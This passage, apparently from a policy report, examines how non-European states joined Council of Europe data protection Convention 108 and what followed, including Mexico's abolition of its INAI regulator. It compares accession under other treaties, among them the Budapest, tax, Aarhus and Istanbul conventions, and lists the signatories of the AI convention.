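| Mexico | 2010 and 2017 | Passed a law for public bodies months before applying, then abolished its authority | Reform before entry, then reversal |

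### Regulators who wanted to join

Tunisia's motives are the best documented. Gaddes (2016), speaking as president of the country's data protection authority, set them out in *Bénéfices & engagements de la Tunisie* at a Strasbourg conference. He put international recognition first and economic gains second. He argued that accession opened the way to an EU adequacy decision, which would make Tunisia attractive to European companies looking for somewhere to process their data. The government had already launched Smart Tunisia, a programme offering €500 million in incentives over five years to create 50,000 jobs in outsourced technology services. Ten years later, Tunisia still has no adequacy decision.

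In other countries, too, the push for accession often came from the regulator. Uruguay's authority campaigned for it. In Mauritius, the Privacy Commissioner, Drudeisha Madhub, deposited the accession documents herself, according to the Council of Europe's *Mauritius joins the Data Protection Convention* (2016). The director of Argentina's agency took part in two sessions of the Senate's foreign affairs committee, which then recommended approval.

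A regulator has its own reasons to want membership. It gains colleagues abroad and a seat on the committee in Strasbourg, and it can cite an outside standard when it asks its government for more independence or money. This resembles the emulation through professional networks that Simmons and colleagues described. These incentives also mean that the treaty's main supporter in each country may be a small public body that the government can weaken.

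### States that were ready before they joined

Uruguay had little left to change because it had had a data protection law since 2008. Neither the Council of Europe nor the European Union insisted on a wholly separate regulator, and Uruguay's is part of AGESIC, the government's agency for electronic government.

Uruguay kept reforming its data protection law after it joined Convention 108. A 2018 law required organisations to report data breaches and required some of them to appoint a data protection officer. Convention 108+ requires organisations to report serious breaches but does not require them to appoint officers. The GDPR requires both, so EU law was probably the main model.

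Argentina had held an EU adequacy decision since 2003, despite a weakness in its supervisory authority. In a 2018 statement published by the Council of Europe, the Argentine government reported that a change in the law had made the authority independent, which it called a key element of international standards. On 27 September 2017, the Committee of Ministers had agreed to invite Argentina to accede, and the president sent the approval bill to Congress in March 2018. The convention may have encouraged the change, but the EU was also about to reassess its older adequacy decisions, which require an independent authority. The authority's head, Beatriz de Anchorena, now chairs the convention's committee.

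Mexico had shown interest in joining by October 2012 (MercoPress, *Council of Europe promotes personal data protection in Latin America*, 2012), but it did not apply until August 2017. In January 2017 it had passed a general law on personal data held by public bodies, adding to its 2010 law on private companies. The convention covers both sectors, so the new law strengthened Mexico's application. Mexico may have timed the application for that reason, or it may simply have applied once its own reforms were complete.

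### Mauritius and the list of things to fix later

Mauritius applied in October 2014. In the Council of Europe's *Draft Opinion on the Request for Accession of the Government of Mauritius* (2014), the committee concluded that the country's 2004 law met the convention's principles on the whole. It recommended an invitation without conditions, but invited the government to deal with several problems in future:

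- The definition of personal data did not use the convention's broader term, an "identifiable" individual.
- People had to pay to see their own data, and the law set no criteria for the fee. It also gave them no right to object to processing.
- The government could exempt data from the whole law on national security grounds. The committee wrote that such exemptions "should not be based solely on the opinion of the Prime Minister".
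- The law did not explain how the government appointed the Data Protection Commissioner. The committee wanted this clarified so that the Commissioner would not take instructions from anyone.

Mauritius joined in June 2016 with the old law still in force and replaced it with the Data Protection Act 2017. The new Act covers identifiable individuals and includes a right to object, so it filled at least two of the gaps. But the GDPR, which the EU had adopted in April 2016, contains both rules. Mauritius therefore had two reasons to make these changes, and its law alone is not enough to tell which mattered more.

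The Act did make it easier for Mauritius to meet the higher standard of Convention 108+. Mauritius was the sixth state to ratify, ahead of most of Europe, according to EPIC's *Mauritius Ratifies Convention 108+, 36 Countries Back Privacy Convention* (2020). Once Convention 108+ takes effect, its new committee will be able to check whether Mauritius has dealt with the rest of the 2014 list, including the security exemption.

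### Tunisia's unfinished law

The committee was stricter with Tunisia. In its opinion, reprinted in the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Opinions* (2015), it found that the 2004 law excluded information "relating to public life" from its definition of personal data. The law also gave public bodies broad exemptions, even when processing sensitive data, which the committee found did not meet the convention's requirements. Nor did the law clearly establish the authority's independence or explain how members could be dismissed. The committee recommended that the ministers invite Tunisia to accede "once it has complied with the observations".

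The ministers invited Tunisia to join in December 2015, within weeks of the opinion. The revised law was still a draft when Gaddes spoke in Strasbourg the following June. He promised that it would apply the same standards to all public bodies, cover biometric data and data on people's sex lives, and turn his authority into an independent body with the power to impose sanctions. The Tunisian news site Nawaat had described reform of the 2004 law as a prerequisite for joining, but Tunisia became a party on 1 November 2017 without reforming it.

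The Council of Europe's *Tunisia, 30th country to sign Convention 108+* (2019) still described the reform as under way in May 2019, and the Council was supporting it through a project for Tunisia's independent institutions. Parliament had not passed the new law when President Kais Saied suspended the legislature in July 2021. Tunisia has not ratified Convention 108+.

Enforcement changed more than the law did, at least for a while. Gaddes presented yearly figures for his authority's efforts to make organisations follow the legal procedures:

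| 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 (to June) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 212 | 149 | 107 | 135 | 101 | 685 | 296 |

The increase came in the year Tunisia applied. In November 2015 the authority sent reminders to 53 large public and private organisations and gave them until May to comply. On 13 June 2016, four days before the Strasbourg conference, it referred twelve of them to the public prosecutor. The person in charge of an organisation could face a year in prison, but the authority could not impose sanctions itself, so the result depended on prosecutors and courts. The authority also held its first press conference in May 2016 and advised on the electoral register, the census and biometric identity cards.

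This is the best evidence from any of the eight states that seeking to join changed what a regulator did, but it is still weak, because an energetic president could have prompted both the application and the enforcement drive.

Tunisia was also a new democracy at the time, the kind of country where Simmons expected a human rights treaty to matter most. Accession gave the authority publicity and arguments, as she would predict. But after Tunisia joined, the Council of Europe could no longer withhold an invitation, and the legal reform stalled.

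### Cabo Verde, Morocco and Senegal

There is less to report on the other three African members. Cabo Verde amended its 2001 law in 2021 and signed Convention 108+ in 2023. The president of its data protection commission travelled to Strasbourg for the committee's June 2025 meeting, but the commission fined nobody in 2022.

Morocco's data protection authority has had more influence abroad than the country's place in the convention would suggest. It sat on the executive committee of the Global Privacy Assembly, the worldwide association of data protection authorities, until September 2025, according to Info CDMX's *Acuerdo 2687/SO/13-08/2025* (2025). The head of Senegal's commission belonged to the bureau that steers the convention's committee, according to the Council of Europe's *Draft Abridged Report* (2025). Yet neither country has signed Convention 108+, and there is no clear sign that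 joining the original convention led either to change its law. Both regulators' activity in international networks shows that officials have absorbed the shared norms, but not that a bank or ministry in Dakar or Rabat treats anyone's data differently.

### Mexico abolishes its regulator

Mexico's regulator, the National Institute for Transparency, Access to Information and Personal Data Protection (INAI), was the strongest of the eight on paper. It oversaw both access to government records and the protection of personal data. Michener and Kwoka (2025) call it a "much-emulated information commission" and a star of global transparency policy.

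The committee took seven weeks to approve Mexico's application. The Council of Europe's *Opinion on the Request for Accession by the United Mexican States* (2017) noted that the constitution guaranteed the independence of INAI, the country's supervisory authority. The Senate appointed INAI's seven commissioners for seven years by a two-thirds vote, after consulting the public, and the commissioners elected their president by secret ballot. The committee found that this complied with the 2001 protocol, which requires supervisory authorities to work "in complete independence".

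The committee also had figures showing that INAI received 1,361 general complaints about personal data and opened 179 inspections between 2011 and 2016. It had started 177 sanction procedures and concluded 113. These numbers are small for a country of well over 100 million people, but they are evidence of a working regulator. Neither Mauritius nor Tunisia had to provide such evidence for the opinions on their laws.

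The committee found gaps. For example, the private-sector law did not cover credit-reporting companies, so it gave people no data protection rights against them. But the committee wrote only that some adjustments "would be welcome". *Publication Of The Approval Of Convention 108* (2018), by the Mexican law firm Basham, Ringe y Correa, predicted that accession would probably lead to reforms. Any reforms that followed were minor, because the private-sector law that Mexico adopted in 2025 was essentially the 2010 one, according to IAPP's *New authority established for personal data protection in Mexico*.

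By May 2023, before anyone had voted to close it, INAI lacked a quorum and could not meet because the president and the Senate had refused to appoint new commissioners. The Centre for Law and Democracy's *Mexico* (2023) reported that more than 70 organisations and individuals had written to senators urging them to fill the seats. The Supreme Court eventually ruled, by three votes to one, that INAI could meet with four commissioners. By then thousands of appeals were waiting, according to Mexico News Daily's *Supreme Court revives transparency agency after months of inactivity*. The two-thirds rule had impressed the committee as a guarantee of independence, but it also let senators disable the regulator by leaving seats empty.

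On 20 November 2024 Mexico's Chamber of Deputies voted to dissolve INAI, the country's data protection authority, and six other autonomous agencies, according to *Mexico risks losing its independent Data Protection Authority* by Mendoza Iserte and Sánchez García, who both worked for INAI. The Senate agreed, and the constitutional amendments took effect on 21 December. New laws followed on 21 March 2025, and the Ministry of Anti-Corruption and Good Governance took over data protection in the private sector. Transparency for the People, a body within the ministry, replaced INAI as the federal guarantor of access to public information, according to White & Case's *Mexico enacts new data protection regime*.

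International IDEA's *Transparency watchdog and other autonomous bodies are abolished* (2024) reports that the governing coalition argued the change would simplify the bureaucracy and reduce costs and corruption. Supporters said that existing ministries, and similar bodies inside Congress and the courts, could do INAI's work. The argument is strongest for private companies, because the new law leaves people's rights and the sanctions largely unchanged, and a determined ministry could fine a bank as readily as INAI did.

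It is much weaker for public bodies, because the executive would be judging its own conduct. The Wilson Center argued that moving the work into ordinary government agencies would make it harder for them to deal with irregularities impartially. José Ramón Cossío, a former Supreme Court justice, objected that a federal ministry has no authority over Congress, the federal courts, the states or the municipalities, so it could do only a small part of what INAI did (Aristegui Noticias, 2024).

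The new arrangement is hard to reconcile with the 2001 protocol. The committee had told Mauritius that its law needed to ensure that the Commissioner received no instructions, and had told Tunisia to remove any doubt about its authority's independence. A ministry is designed to take instructions from the president. Mexico could reply that the protocol does not require a particular institution and that Uruguay's regulator also sits inside a government agency. But both countries would have to show that their regulators are free to decide cases, and Mexico would have to show this for a ministry whose head serves in the cabinet.

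During the debate, INAI's president, Adrián Alcalá, reminded the president of the Senate of Mexico's international obligations on transparency, according to Animal Político (2024). Simmons described this mechanism, in which campaigners and officials use a treaty against their own government. Here it failed against a coalition with enough votes to amend the constitution.

### The response from Strasbourg

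The convention's committee has met three times since the new laws took effect, in June and November 2025 and in June 2026, and none of its published reports on those meetings mentions Mexico. Mexico's seat was empty at both 2025 meetings. The reports are brief, so delegates may have raised the matter privately, but the Council of Europe has published no opinion on whether Mexico still meets the protocol. In June 2026 its *Mexico* page still listed the data protection authority as the Federal Institute of Access to Public Information, INAI's name before 2015.

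The Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2025) on the November meeting lists 22 of the 55 parties as absent, including Denmark and the Netherlands. Missing a meeting means little by itself, but parties from outside the Council of Europe were absent at a higher rate. Mauritius, Mexico, Morocco, Senegal and Tunisia sent nobody, and only Argentina, Cabo Verde and Uruguay attended.

### Russia stays in the convention

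Russia is a harder test of what the convention can do about a party whose conduct departs from its purpose. It remains a party although the Council of Europe expelled it in March 2022 over its invasion of Ukraine. A week later, the Committee of Ministers resolved to set the terms of Russia's participation separately for each convention open to non-members. Russia is still listed among the delegations for the convention committee's two meetings in 2025, although it sent nobody to either.

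Russia therefore keeps its basic obligations and still benefits from the convention's rule on data flows. It lost its veto over applicants along with its seat on the Committee of Ministers. It could regain a veto by ratifying Convention 108+, but it has not done so.

Russia ceased to be bound by the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022, so people there can no longer ask the European Court of Human Rights to rule on new violations of their privacy. In 2015 the court found that Russia's system for intercepting mobile phone calls violated the right to private life. The court provides some of the enforcement that Convention 108 lacks, but only for members of the Council of Europe, so it does not cover the eight states that joined the convention from outside the Council.

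The other parties could try to go further, because general treaty law lets them suspend or end a treaty with a state that has seriously breached it, if they all agree. But ending Convention 108 for Russia would remove an international obligation that protects people there, and the Russian government might welcome that.

### Why the convention cannot do much about reversal

Under Convention 108, the Council of Europe has most of its influence before a state joins. After accession there are no regular reports or reviews. Article 19 allows the committee to propose ways to improve the convention's application and, if a party asks, to give an opinion on a question about it. Any of the other 54 parties could therefore ask whether a Mexican ministry can be an independent authority, but there is no public sign that any has done so.

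Convention 108+ will add reviews, but only for states that ratify it, and a government that plans to weaken its regulator has good reason not to. Mexico, the outside member that has moved furthest from the standard, has not signed. If the four missing ratifications came through, the new committee could review Uruguay, Argentina and Mauritius, which have mostly moved towards the standard, but not Mexico.

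The AI convention has similar limits, and a ministry like Mexico's might even qualify as its oversight body.

Greenleaf argues in *NGO Observers & Convention 108+* that diplomatic caution may also keep governments from blowing the whistle on one another, whereas non-governmental organisations (NGOs) have no such constraint. He points out that NGOs have an interest in every party's standards, because each party's duty to let data flow freely affects people in all the other countries. An NGO can also use accession as leverage at home by pressing its government to meet every requirement before the country joins.

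The three organisations behind the 2019 proposals on reviews under Convention 108+ were the Australian Privacy Foundation, EPIC and Privacy International. Greenleaf, who works with the first of them, lists what they obtained:

- Observers may see the preparatory reports of the expert groups and comment on the questionnaires that states answer.
- The experts must take NGO reports into account and pay particular attention to how democracy and the rule of law affect data protection.
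- "Significant non-compliance" with the convention is now one of the criteria in the procedure.
- Each report must give details of how far the country has implemented its law, the sanctions it has applied and the remedies people have obtained.

The last change would have affected the opinions described above. The 2014 opinion on Mauritius and the 2015 opinion on Tunisia are almost entirely about the wording of laws, and the figures on Mexico do not include outcomes for the people who complained.

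The drafters refused to place an observer in every expert group. They also declined to stress that exemptions for defence and national security must meet the conditions in Article 11 of Convention 108+, though the questionnaire covers the point. In June 2025 the committee adopted a document on how to interpret Article 11, and the United Kingdom abstained.

All of this depends on NGOs taking part. Only five had observer status when Greenleaf wrote *Implementing Convention 108+*, and he urged more to apply. A rule that lets observers comment will not help much with a country that no accredited group follows closely.

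### What eight cases can show about cause

Mexico shows that membership does not guarantee an independent regulator, even where the constitution protected the regulator when the state joined. The committee's conditions were not always binding either, since Tunisia became a party without first changing the law that the committee had told it to change.

Proving that the treaty caused a reform is harder. Mauritius, Uruguay and Cabo Verde improved their laws after joining, but Brazil and Kenya passed European-style laws without joining. Separating the convention's influence from the EU's would require a change that the committee had requested, that the GDPR did not also encourage, and that came soon after the request. None of the eight provides a clear example. Tunisia's enforcement drive comes closest, but Tunisia applied to join partly because it hoped for an EU adequacy decision.

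The convention can also affect applicants that have not joined. Costa Rica has been the subject of an expert evaluation for accession since about 2020, and in November 2025 the committee was still discussing what to do about it. If an evaluation leads such a country to reform, as the proposals for Burkina Faso's law might have done, a study of the parties alone would miss that effect.

Mexico's reversal is similarly ambiguous evidence against the treaty. Some governments may have considered weakening their regulators and held back to avoid breaking an international commitment, but nobody would have recorded it. The reversal shows only that the commitment was not strong enough to stop Mexico's government, which had a large majority and faced no penalty from Strasbourg.

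Two predictions from treaty theory fit these cases only partly. Downs and colleagues would expect states to join when they already comply, which fits Uruguay well and Tunisia badly. The managerial school would expect failures to come from a lack of money and skill, which partly fits Tunisia, whose authority is small. It does not fit Mexico, because INAI had experienced staff and an international reputation, and politicians closed it on purpose.

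At the November 2025 meeting, Gabon and the Philippines said that they intended to accede to Convention 108+, which may lead to better evidence. Neither has joined yet, so researchers can still record what their laws require and how their regulators behave now, then see which changes follow the committee's requests and which of those changes last.

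## How other treaties open to outside states have fared

Convention 108 may have attracted only eight outside members because governments dislike joining treaties that Europeans wrote, or because it offers them too little. Other treaties with similar accession rules help distinguish these explanations. The closest match is the Convention on Cybercrime, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in Budapest in 2001. Outside states join it by much the same procedure.

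### The Budapest Convention's wider membership

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime had 82 parties on 2 June 2026, and another 13 states had been invited to join, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). The Council of Europe's *Joining the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 37 parties from outside the organisation. Canada, Japan and the United States helped negotiate the text, so the other 34 joined a treaty that other governments had written.

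Reluctance to join a European treaty cannot explain the difference, because many of the same governments are involved, and they will join a Council of Europe treaty when they want what it offers. Six of Convention 108's eight outside members also belong to the Budapest Convention, and the other two, Mexico and Uruguay, have been invited to join it. Of the seven countries with EU adequacy decisions that stayed out of Convention 108, six are parties to the Budapest Convention, and the seventh, South Korea, has been invited to join.

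Between December 2023 and May 2026, fourteen outside states joined the Budapest Convention, including Cameroon and Papua New Guinea, while none joined Convention 108.

Helping to write the text has not always led to membership. South Africa took part in the negotiations and signed, but 25 years after the convention opened it has still not ratified. Ireland, the only Council of Europe member that is not a party, has not ratified either. The non-European states that signed the AI convention could also fail to ratify it.

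### What members get

Every party runs a contact point that is open day and night. If police in Ghana trace a fraud to an email account whose provider keeps its data in Romania, they can ask Romania's contact point to preserve the data before anyone deletes it. Romania then holds the data for at least 60 days to give Ghana time to send a formal request for it. The same channels work for any crime that leaves electronic evidence, including murder and kidnapping.

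A state outside the convention can still ask Romania for help, but it has to rely on other agreements or on goodwill. Access to help under the convention is the member-only benefit that Barrett's model requires. This benefit grows with membership, because each new party adds a police force that can be asked for evidence, whereas in the ten-state example it stayed the same however many states joined.

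Members also get a seat on the Cybercrime Convention Committee, which interprets the treaty, reviews how parties carry it out and prepares new agreements. A state that had no part in writing the 2001 text can therefore help write later agreements. This partly answers the complaint that late joiners have no say, although they still have to accept the original text first.

The Council of Europe adds that private companies seem more likely to cooperate with police from member countries. Joining also brings some burdens, although the Council's promotional leaflet says there are "no disadvantages". A state must normally have at least a draft law in line with the convention before it applies, and it must answer other countries' requests as well as send its own.

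Funded training begins before a state joins. Since 2014, the Council of Europe has run a cybercrime programme office in Bucharest that helps governments draft laws and trains police, prosecutors and judges. According to the Council of Europe's *Antigua and Barbuda and Malaysia have been invited to accede* (2025), the two invitations were partly a result of this work and in turn allow more support. According to CADE's *Seychelles invited to join Budapest Convention on Cybercrime*, Seychelles also took part in training before its invitation, which gave it an observer's seat on the committee.

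A treaty's subject may matter as much as the help offered to states that join. The Budapest Convention gives a government's own police new powers, while Convention 108 limits what ministries and police can do with personal data. An interior minister therefore has a reason to support the first and may resist the second.

### What happened to national laws

Each year the programme office surveys the laws of all 193 UN members. The Council of Europe's *The global state of cybercrime legislation 2013* (2026) gives these figures:

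| States with | January 2013 | January 2018 | February 2020 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership, a signature or an invitation | 57 (30%) | 71 (37%) | 74 (38%) | 97 (50%) |
| Laws that draw on the convention | 124 (64%) | 142 (74%) | 153 (79%) | 164 (85%) |
| Cybercrime offences largely in place | 70 (36%) | 93 (48%) | 106 (55%) | 134 (69%) |
| Specific procedural powers largely in place | 50 (26%) | 74 (38%) | 82 (42%) | 104 (54%) |

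Procedural powers are the tools investigators use, such as orders to preserve or hand over data. They spread more slowly than criminal offences, partly because governments hesitate to create powers that their police and courts cannot yet use.

At least 67 states have drawn on the convention without joining, signing or receiving an invitation, and at least 23 states that were not parties had the procedural powers. The convention has therefore influenced far more countries than have joined it.

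The survey also shows that members can fall short. Of 48 European states, 45 are parties, but only 37 had the specific powers largely in place. At least eight European parties therefore did not, by the survey's measure, although some may be able to use general powers of search and seizure instead.

Outside Europe, the powers spread furthest where membership grew most. In Africa, the number of states with a formal link to the convention rose from 3 to 18, and the number with the powers rose from 5 to 27. In Asia, the number with a link rose from 2 to 8, but the number with the powers rose only from 8 to 12, which is fewer than in 2018. Either a selection effect or the training could explain this pattern. In Africa, 53 of 54 states took part in the Council of Europe's activities, compared with 36 of 42 in Asia.

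The office that runs the training also conducts the survey, which it describes as cursory. A law counted as "largely in place" may not fully meet the convention. The survey found drafts that had been pending for years and laws that lacked the regulations needed to apply them. It does not separately count the human rights safeguards that should limit the new powers, or how often police use those powers. The figures are good evidence that written rules have spread, but weaker evidence that practice has changed.

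### The slow Second Protocol

The Budapest Convention's Second Protocol requires more of its members. It lets investigators in one country order a company in another to reveal who holds an account, without going through the other government first. It also speeds up cooperation in emergencies and sets rules for protecting the personal data that police exchange.

Twenty-two states signed the protocol on the day it opened in May 2022. By December 2025 it had 52 signatories but only two ratifications, from Serbia and Japan. Hungary ratified in February 2026 and Costa Rica in April, according to the Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention*. The protocol is now one ratification short of the five it needs to enter into force.

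Even states that have ratified kept some control. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime* lists Costa Rica's conditions, which include notifying its prosecutors of every order a foreign authority sends to a company there. A prosecutor, court or other independent authority must also have issued or supervised the order. Hungary set similar terms.

Progress has been slow, as with Convention 108+, but reluctance may not be the only cause. The Council of Europe reports that 30 to 40 countries are changing their laws to fit the protocol, which takes time. Two of the four ratifications came from outside Europe, so non-European states have been no slower than European ones.

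### The rival UN convention

China is neither a party to the Budapest Convention nor an observer, and it has consistently backed Russian proposals for a UN treaty on cybercrime, according to EU Cyber Direct, an EU-funded project on cyber diplomacy. Of the states that belonged to the Council of Europe in 2001, only Russia never signed the Budapest Convention. It objected to an article that lets investigators obtain data stored in another country with the consent of someone lawfully authorized to disclose it.

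The UN General Assembly adopted the resulting Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025. By 4 December 2026 it had 96 signatories but only three of the 40 ratifications it needs, according to *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026). Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam have ratified it. The United States has not signed. After the ceremony in Hanoi, its State Department told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that it was still reviewing the text.

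A UN treaty appeals to states outside Europe because every UN member could take part in drafting it and because, unlike under the Budapest Convention, no existing party can veto an applicant. China's official strategy also favours a larger UN role in fighting cybercrime.

Countries can sign the UN convention without rejecting the Budapest Convention. Of the 82 Budapest parties, 43 had also signed the UN convention by 25 September 2026, based on a comparison with the signatories listed in the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* and its later updates. The European Commission proposed that the EU sign in order to improve cooperation with countries outside the Budapest Convention, according to EU Reporter's *Commission proposes the UN Convention against Cybercrime* (2025). The Budapest Convention also grew fastest between 2022 and 2025, while the UN talks were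 under way.

A treaty that nearly every government can sign has drawbacks. Russia wanted the UN cybercrime convention to cover extremism, subversion and discrediting the authorities, but the final text concentrates on offences such as hacking and fraud, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*. Russia disagrees with parts of the result and plans to ratify with reservations. Qatar has ratified without accepting the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and the sharing of intimate images without consent, which it considers contrary to Islamic law and its own values. Vietnam declared that it will apply the convention according to its own constitution and laws. All three states that have ratified refused to let the International Court of Justice settle disputes about the convention.

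Governments have also failed to agree on how much civil society can take part in the convention's meetings. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, describe proposals that could restrict discussion of the situation in particular countries. Such a rule would make it hard for a non-governmental organisation to report that a member was abusing its new powers.

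For AI, the important difference is which countries take part. The Budapest Convention includes the United States but not China, and China has signed the UN convention but the United States has not.

### Tax and the pressure to join

The Convention on Mutual Administrative Assistance in Tax Matters has the most outside members of any treaty compared here. The Council of Europe and the OECD wrote it in 1988 so that tax authorities could exchange information about people and companies with money abroad. At first only members of the two organisations could join, and 14 states had ratified it by May 2010. A protocol that opened for signature that month updated the rules on exchanging information and let other countries join.

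The OECD's *Jurisdictions Participating in the Convention on Mutual Administrative Assistance in Tax Matters* (2026) lists 152 jurisdictions covered by the convention on 15 January 2026. Seventeen were territories, such as Bermuda and Hong Kong, to which a state had extended it. Of the 135 states, 88 had never belonged to the Council of Europe, and 81 of those had ratified. Zimbabwe ratified in August, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Mutual Administrative Assistance in Tax Matters*.

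Members get information that they would struggle to obtain alone. In 2024, developing countries that automatically exchanged account data learned of 53 million accounts worth €2.7 trillion, according to Regfollower, a tax news service. They received data on about two and a half times as many accounts as they reported to others. Poorer countries therefore have a reason to join even without pressure, although automatic exchange requires a further agreement and secure systems.

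Countries were also under strong pressure to join. The G20, a group of large economies, has encouraged countries to sign since 2009, and in September 2013 its leaders called on all countries to join without delay, according to International Tax Review's *Global agreement expands international tax cooperation*. In December 2017 the EU published its first blacklist of uncooperative tax jurisdictions. To meet one of its criteria, a country must have ratified the convention or have equivalent agreements with every EU member state, according to EUbusiness.

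The EU blacklist probably had less effect on signing than its reputation suggests. By the end of 2016, when the EU had only just begun to screen countries, 51 of the 88 outside states had already signed. *Does the threat of being blacklisted change behavior?* (Collin 2020) studied the screening of more than 80 jurisdictions using a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above a cut-off with those just below it. IFC Review's *Three years after the EU blacklist arrived, what has changed* reports no evidence that jurisdictions selected by the EU were more likely to sign the convention, although the EU had often criticised them for not doing so. Many countries may have signed because of the earlier G20 campaign, whose effect cannot be measured by studying the EU's screening.

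Some cases do fit the blacklist explanation. Trinidad and Tobago ratified in December 2024 and Fiji signed in January 2026, and the EU has taken both off its list, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU updates its list of non-cooperative jurisdictions for tax purposes*. The EU removed Samoa at the same time, but Samoa had ratified in 2016, so it had been listed for other reasons.

Pressure has worked less well on the United States. It signed the 2010 protocol on the day it opened but has never ratified it, so it still belongs only to the 1988 version. The Official Journal of the European Union's *The EU list of non-cooperative jurisdictions for tax purposes* (2025) faults American Samoa, a US territory, for not joining the amended convention, either directly or through the United States, which is not itself on the list. A blacklist for AI rules would face the same difficulty, since the governments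 with the most advanced AI developers are among the hardest to punish.

The convention also lets members opt out of some obligations. China joined but announced that it would not help other countries collect unpaid taxes. Such opt-outs make wide membership easier but reduce what it achieves.

### Aarhus and the price of a strong complaints procedure

The Aarhus Convention of 1998 gives people rights to get environmental information, take part in decisions and go to court. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) wrote it, but UN members outside its region can join if the parties approve. Only Guinea-Bissau has done so. It acceded on 4 April 2023 as the 47th party, VOA reported. Uzbekistan has joined since, but it is within UNECE's region, which includes Central Asia.

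Guinea-Bissau's environment minister hoped the Aarhus Convention would help the country fight climate change and protect its biodiversity, according to UNECE's *Guinea-Bissau accedes to the Aarhus Convention* (2023). The country could have passed a law on environmental information without joining, and its neighbours took on no new obligations to it when it joined. In Barrett's terms, the convention has almost no benefits reserved for members.

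The Aarhus Convention's obligations, however, are demanding. Members of the public and environmental groups can complain free of charge to a compliance committee, which examines whether a government has broken the treaty. The committee has more cases than it can handle, and some governments resent its findings, according to *Aarhus Convention* (2026) by the EEB, a network of environmental groups that supports the procedure and so has a stake in the dispute. Belarus left the convention in 2022, after the other parties suspended some of its rights over its treatment of an environmental group.

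Wealthy members have not set newcomers a good example on funding. In July 2026, more than half the parties had not yet contributed for the year, including the EU, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Guinea-Bissau, according to the EEB (2026).

The rights in the Aarhus Convention spread to Latin America and the Caribbean through a separate treaty rather than through accession. Governments in the region wrote their own agreement, which kept much of the convention's substance, and adopted it in 2018 at Escazú in Costa Rica.

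The general duties in the AI convention are closer to the Aarhus rights than to police cooperation, because they mostly protect people from their own authorities. The AI convention has no complaints procedure, which should make states more willing to join but also let them ignore it more easily.

### Istanbul, Oviedo and disputed values

Two Council of Europe treaties show what happens when founding members disagree about the values behind a text. One is the Istanbul Convention of 2011, which requires states to prevent violence against women, protect victims and prosecute offenders, and has independent experts review how they do so. By 2025 its parties were the EU and 38 states, all of them Council of Europe members. Canada, Japan, Mexico and the United States could sign because they took part in the drafting, but none had.

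Much of the opposition concerns the treaty's definition of gender as socially constructed roles. Bulgaria's Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that the convention was incompatible with the country's constitution. Türkiye, the first state to ratify, withdrew in 2021. Latvia's parliament voted to leave in October 2025, but the president sent the law back for reconsideration. Outside governments with similar objections had little reason to join a treaty that Europeans were still disputing.

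The Oviedo Convention of 1997 sets limits on medicine and research, including a ban on creating human embryos for research. Its parties, about 30 in all, are all members of the Council of Europe. Neither the United Kingdom nor Germany joined, because the United Kingdom considered the convention too restrictive on embryo research and critics in Germany considered it too permissive on research involving people who cannot consent. Biomedical rules can still spread without a treaty, since researchers and funders also follow non-binding international ethical guidelines.

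AI rules could run into either kind of problem. Few governments openly oppose testing AI systems for reliability, but they disagree about surveillance, online speech and how much to restrict research.

### Comparing the six treaties

In the table, outside members are parties from outside the Council of Europe, excluding Russia. For the Aarhus Convention, they are parties from outside UNECE's region. The ratings in the middle columns are rough judgements. The table leaves out the UN convention because it has no smaller founding group for outsiders to join.

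| Treaty | Benefit reserved for members | Depth | Outside pressure | Funded assistance | Outside members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | High: information on accounts abroad | Moderate, with opt-outs | Strong: G20 and EU | Some | 82 |
| Budapest | High: electronic evidence | Moderate: offences and police powers | Little | Extensive | 37 |
| Convention 108 | Modest: easier data flows | Moderate: a law and a regulator | Indirect, through EU adequacy | Some | 8 |
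| Aarhus | Very low | High: public complaints | None | Little | 1 |
| Istanbul | Very low | High: expert monitoring | Little | Little | 0 |
| Oviedo | Very low | Moderate: limits on research | None | Little | 0 |

Wide membership is most clearly associated with benefits that members get from one another. The two treaties with the most outside members both help governments obtain information from other countries that they could not easily get alone. This fits Barrett's model. But each treaty also had strong pressure or extensive training to support it, so neither shows whether the benefit alone would have been enough.

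Membership in the tax convention rose sharply after 2010, but its history doesn't settle whether opening the treaty to outside states caused the increase. Within about two years of one another, governments opened the treaty, updated its rules and began pressing countries to sign, and any of the three could have been the cause.

The effect of depth is also hard to judge from the table. The Aarhus and Istanbul conventions are deep and almost no outside states have joined them, but they also offer members little in return and cover politically sensitive subjects. The Budapest Convention's Second Protocol is a better test, because its potential members already belong to the same treaty, receive the same training and stand to gain more from cooperation. They have still been slow to ratify it. Depth therefore seems to slow ratification even when the benefits are large, although four years may be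 too short to judge.

With six treaties and four possible explanations, replacing one treaty with another could change the pattern. None of the six has both the United States and China as parties to its current text.

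## Who has signed the AI convention and on what terms

The AI convention has 21 signatories and two ratifications, and it has not entered into force. The European Union ratified it in May 2026. On 28 October, Bosnia and Herzegovina became the first Council of Europe member to ratify it, according to the organisation's October list of treaty actions. The November list has no entry on the convention up to the 26th.

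### Seventeen signatures in the first year, four in the second

The table groups the signatories by date, using the Council of Europe convention's entry in the Dutch government's treaty database.

| Period | Council of Europe members | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Opening day, 5 September 2024 | Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, United Kingdom | EU, Israel, United States |
| Rest of the first year | Liechtenstein, Montenegro, Switzerland, Ukraine | Canada, Japan, Uruguay |
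| Second year | Albania, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, North Macedonia | None |
| Since 5 September 2026 | None | None |

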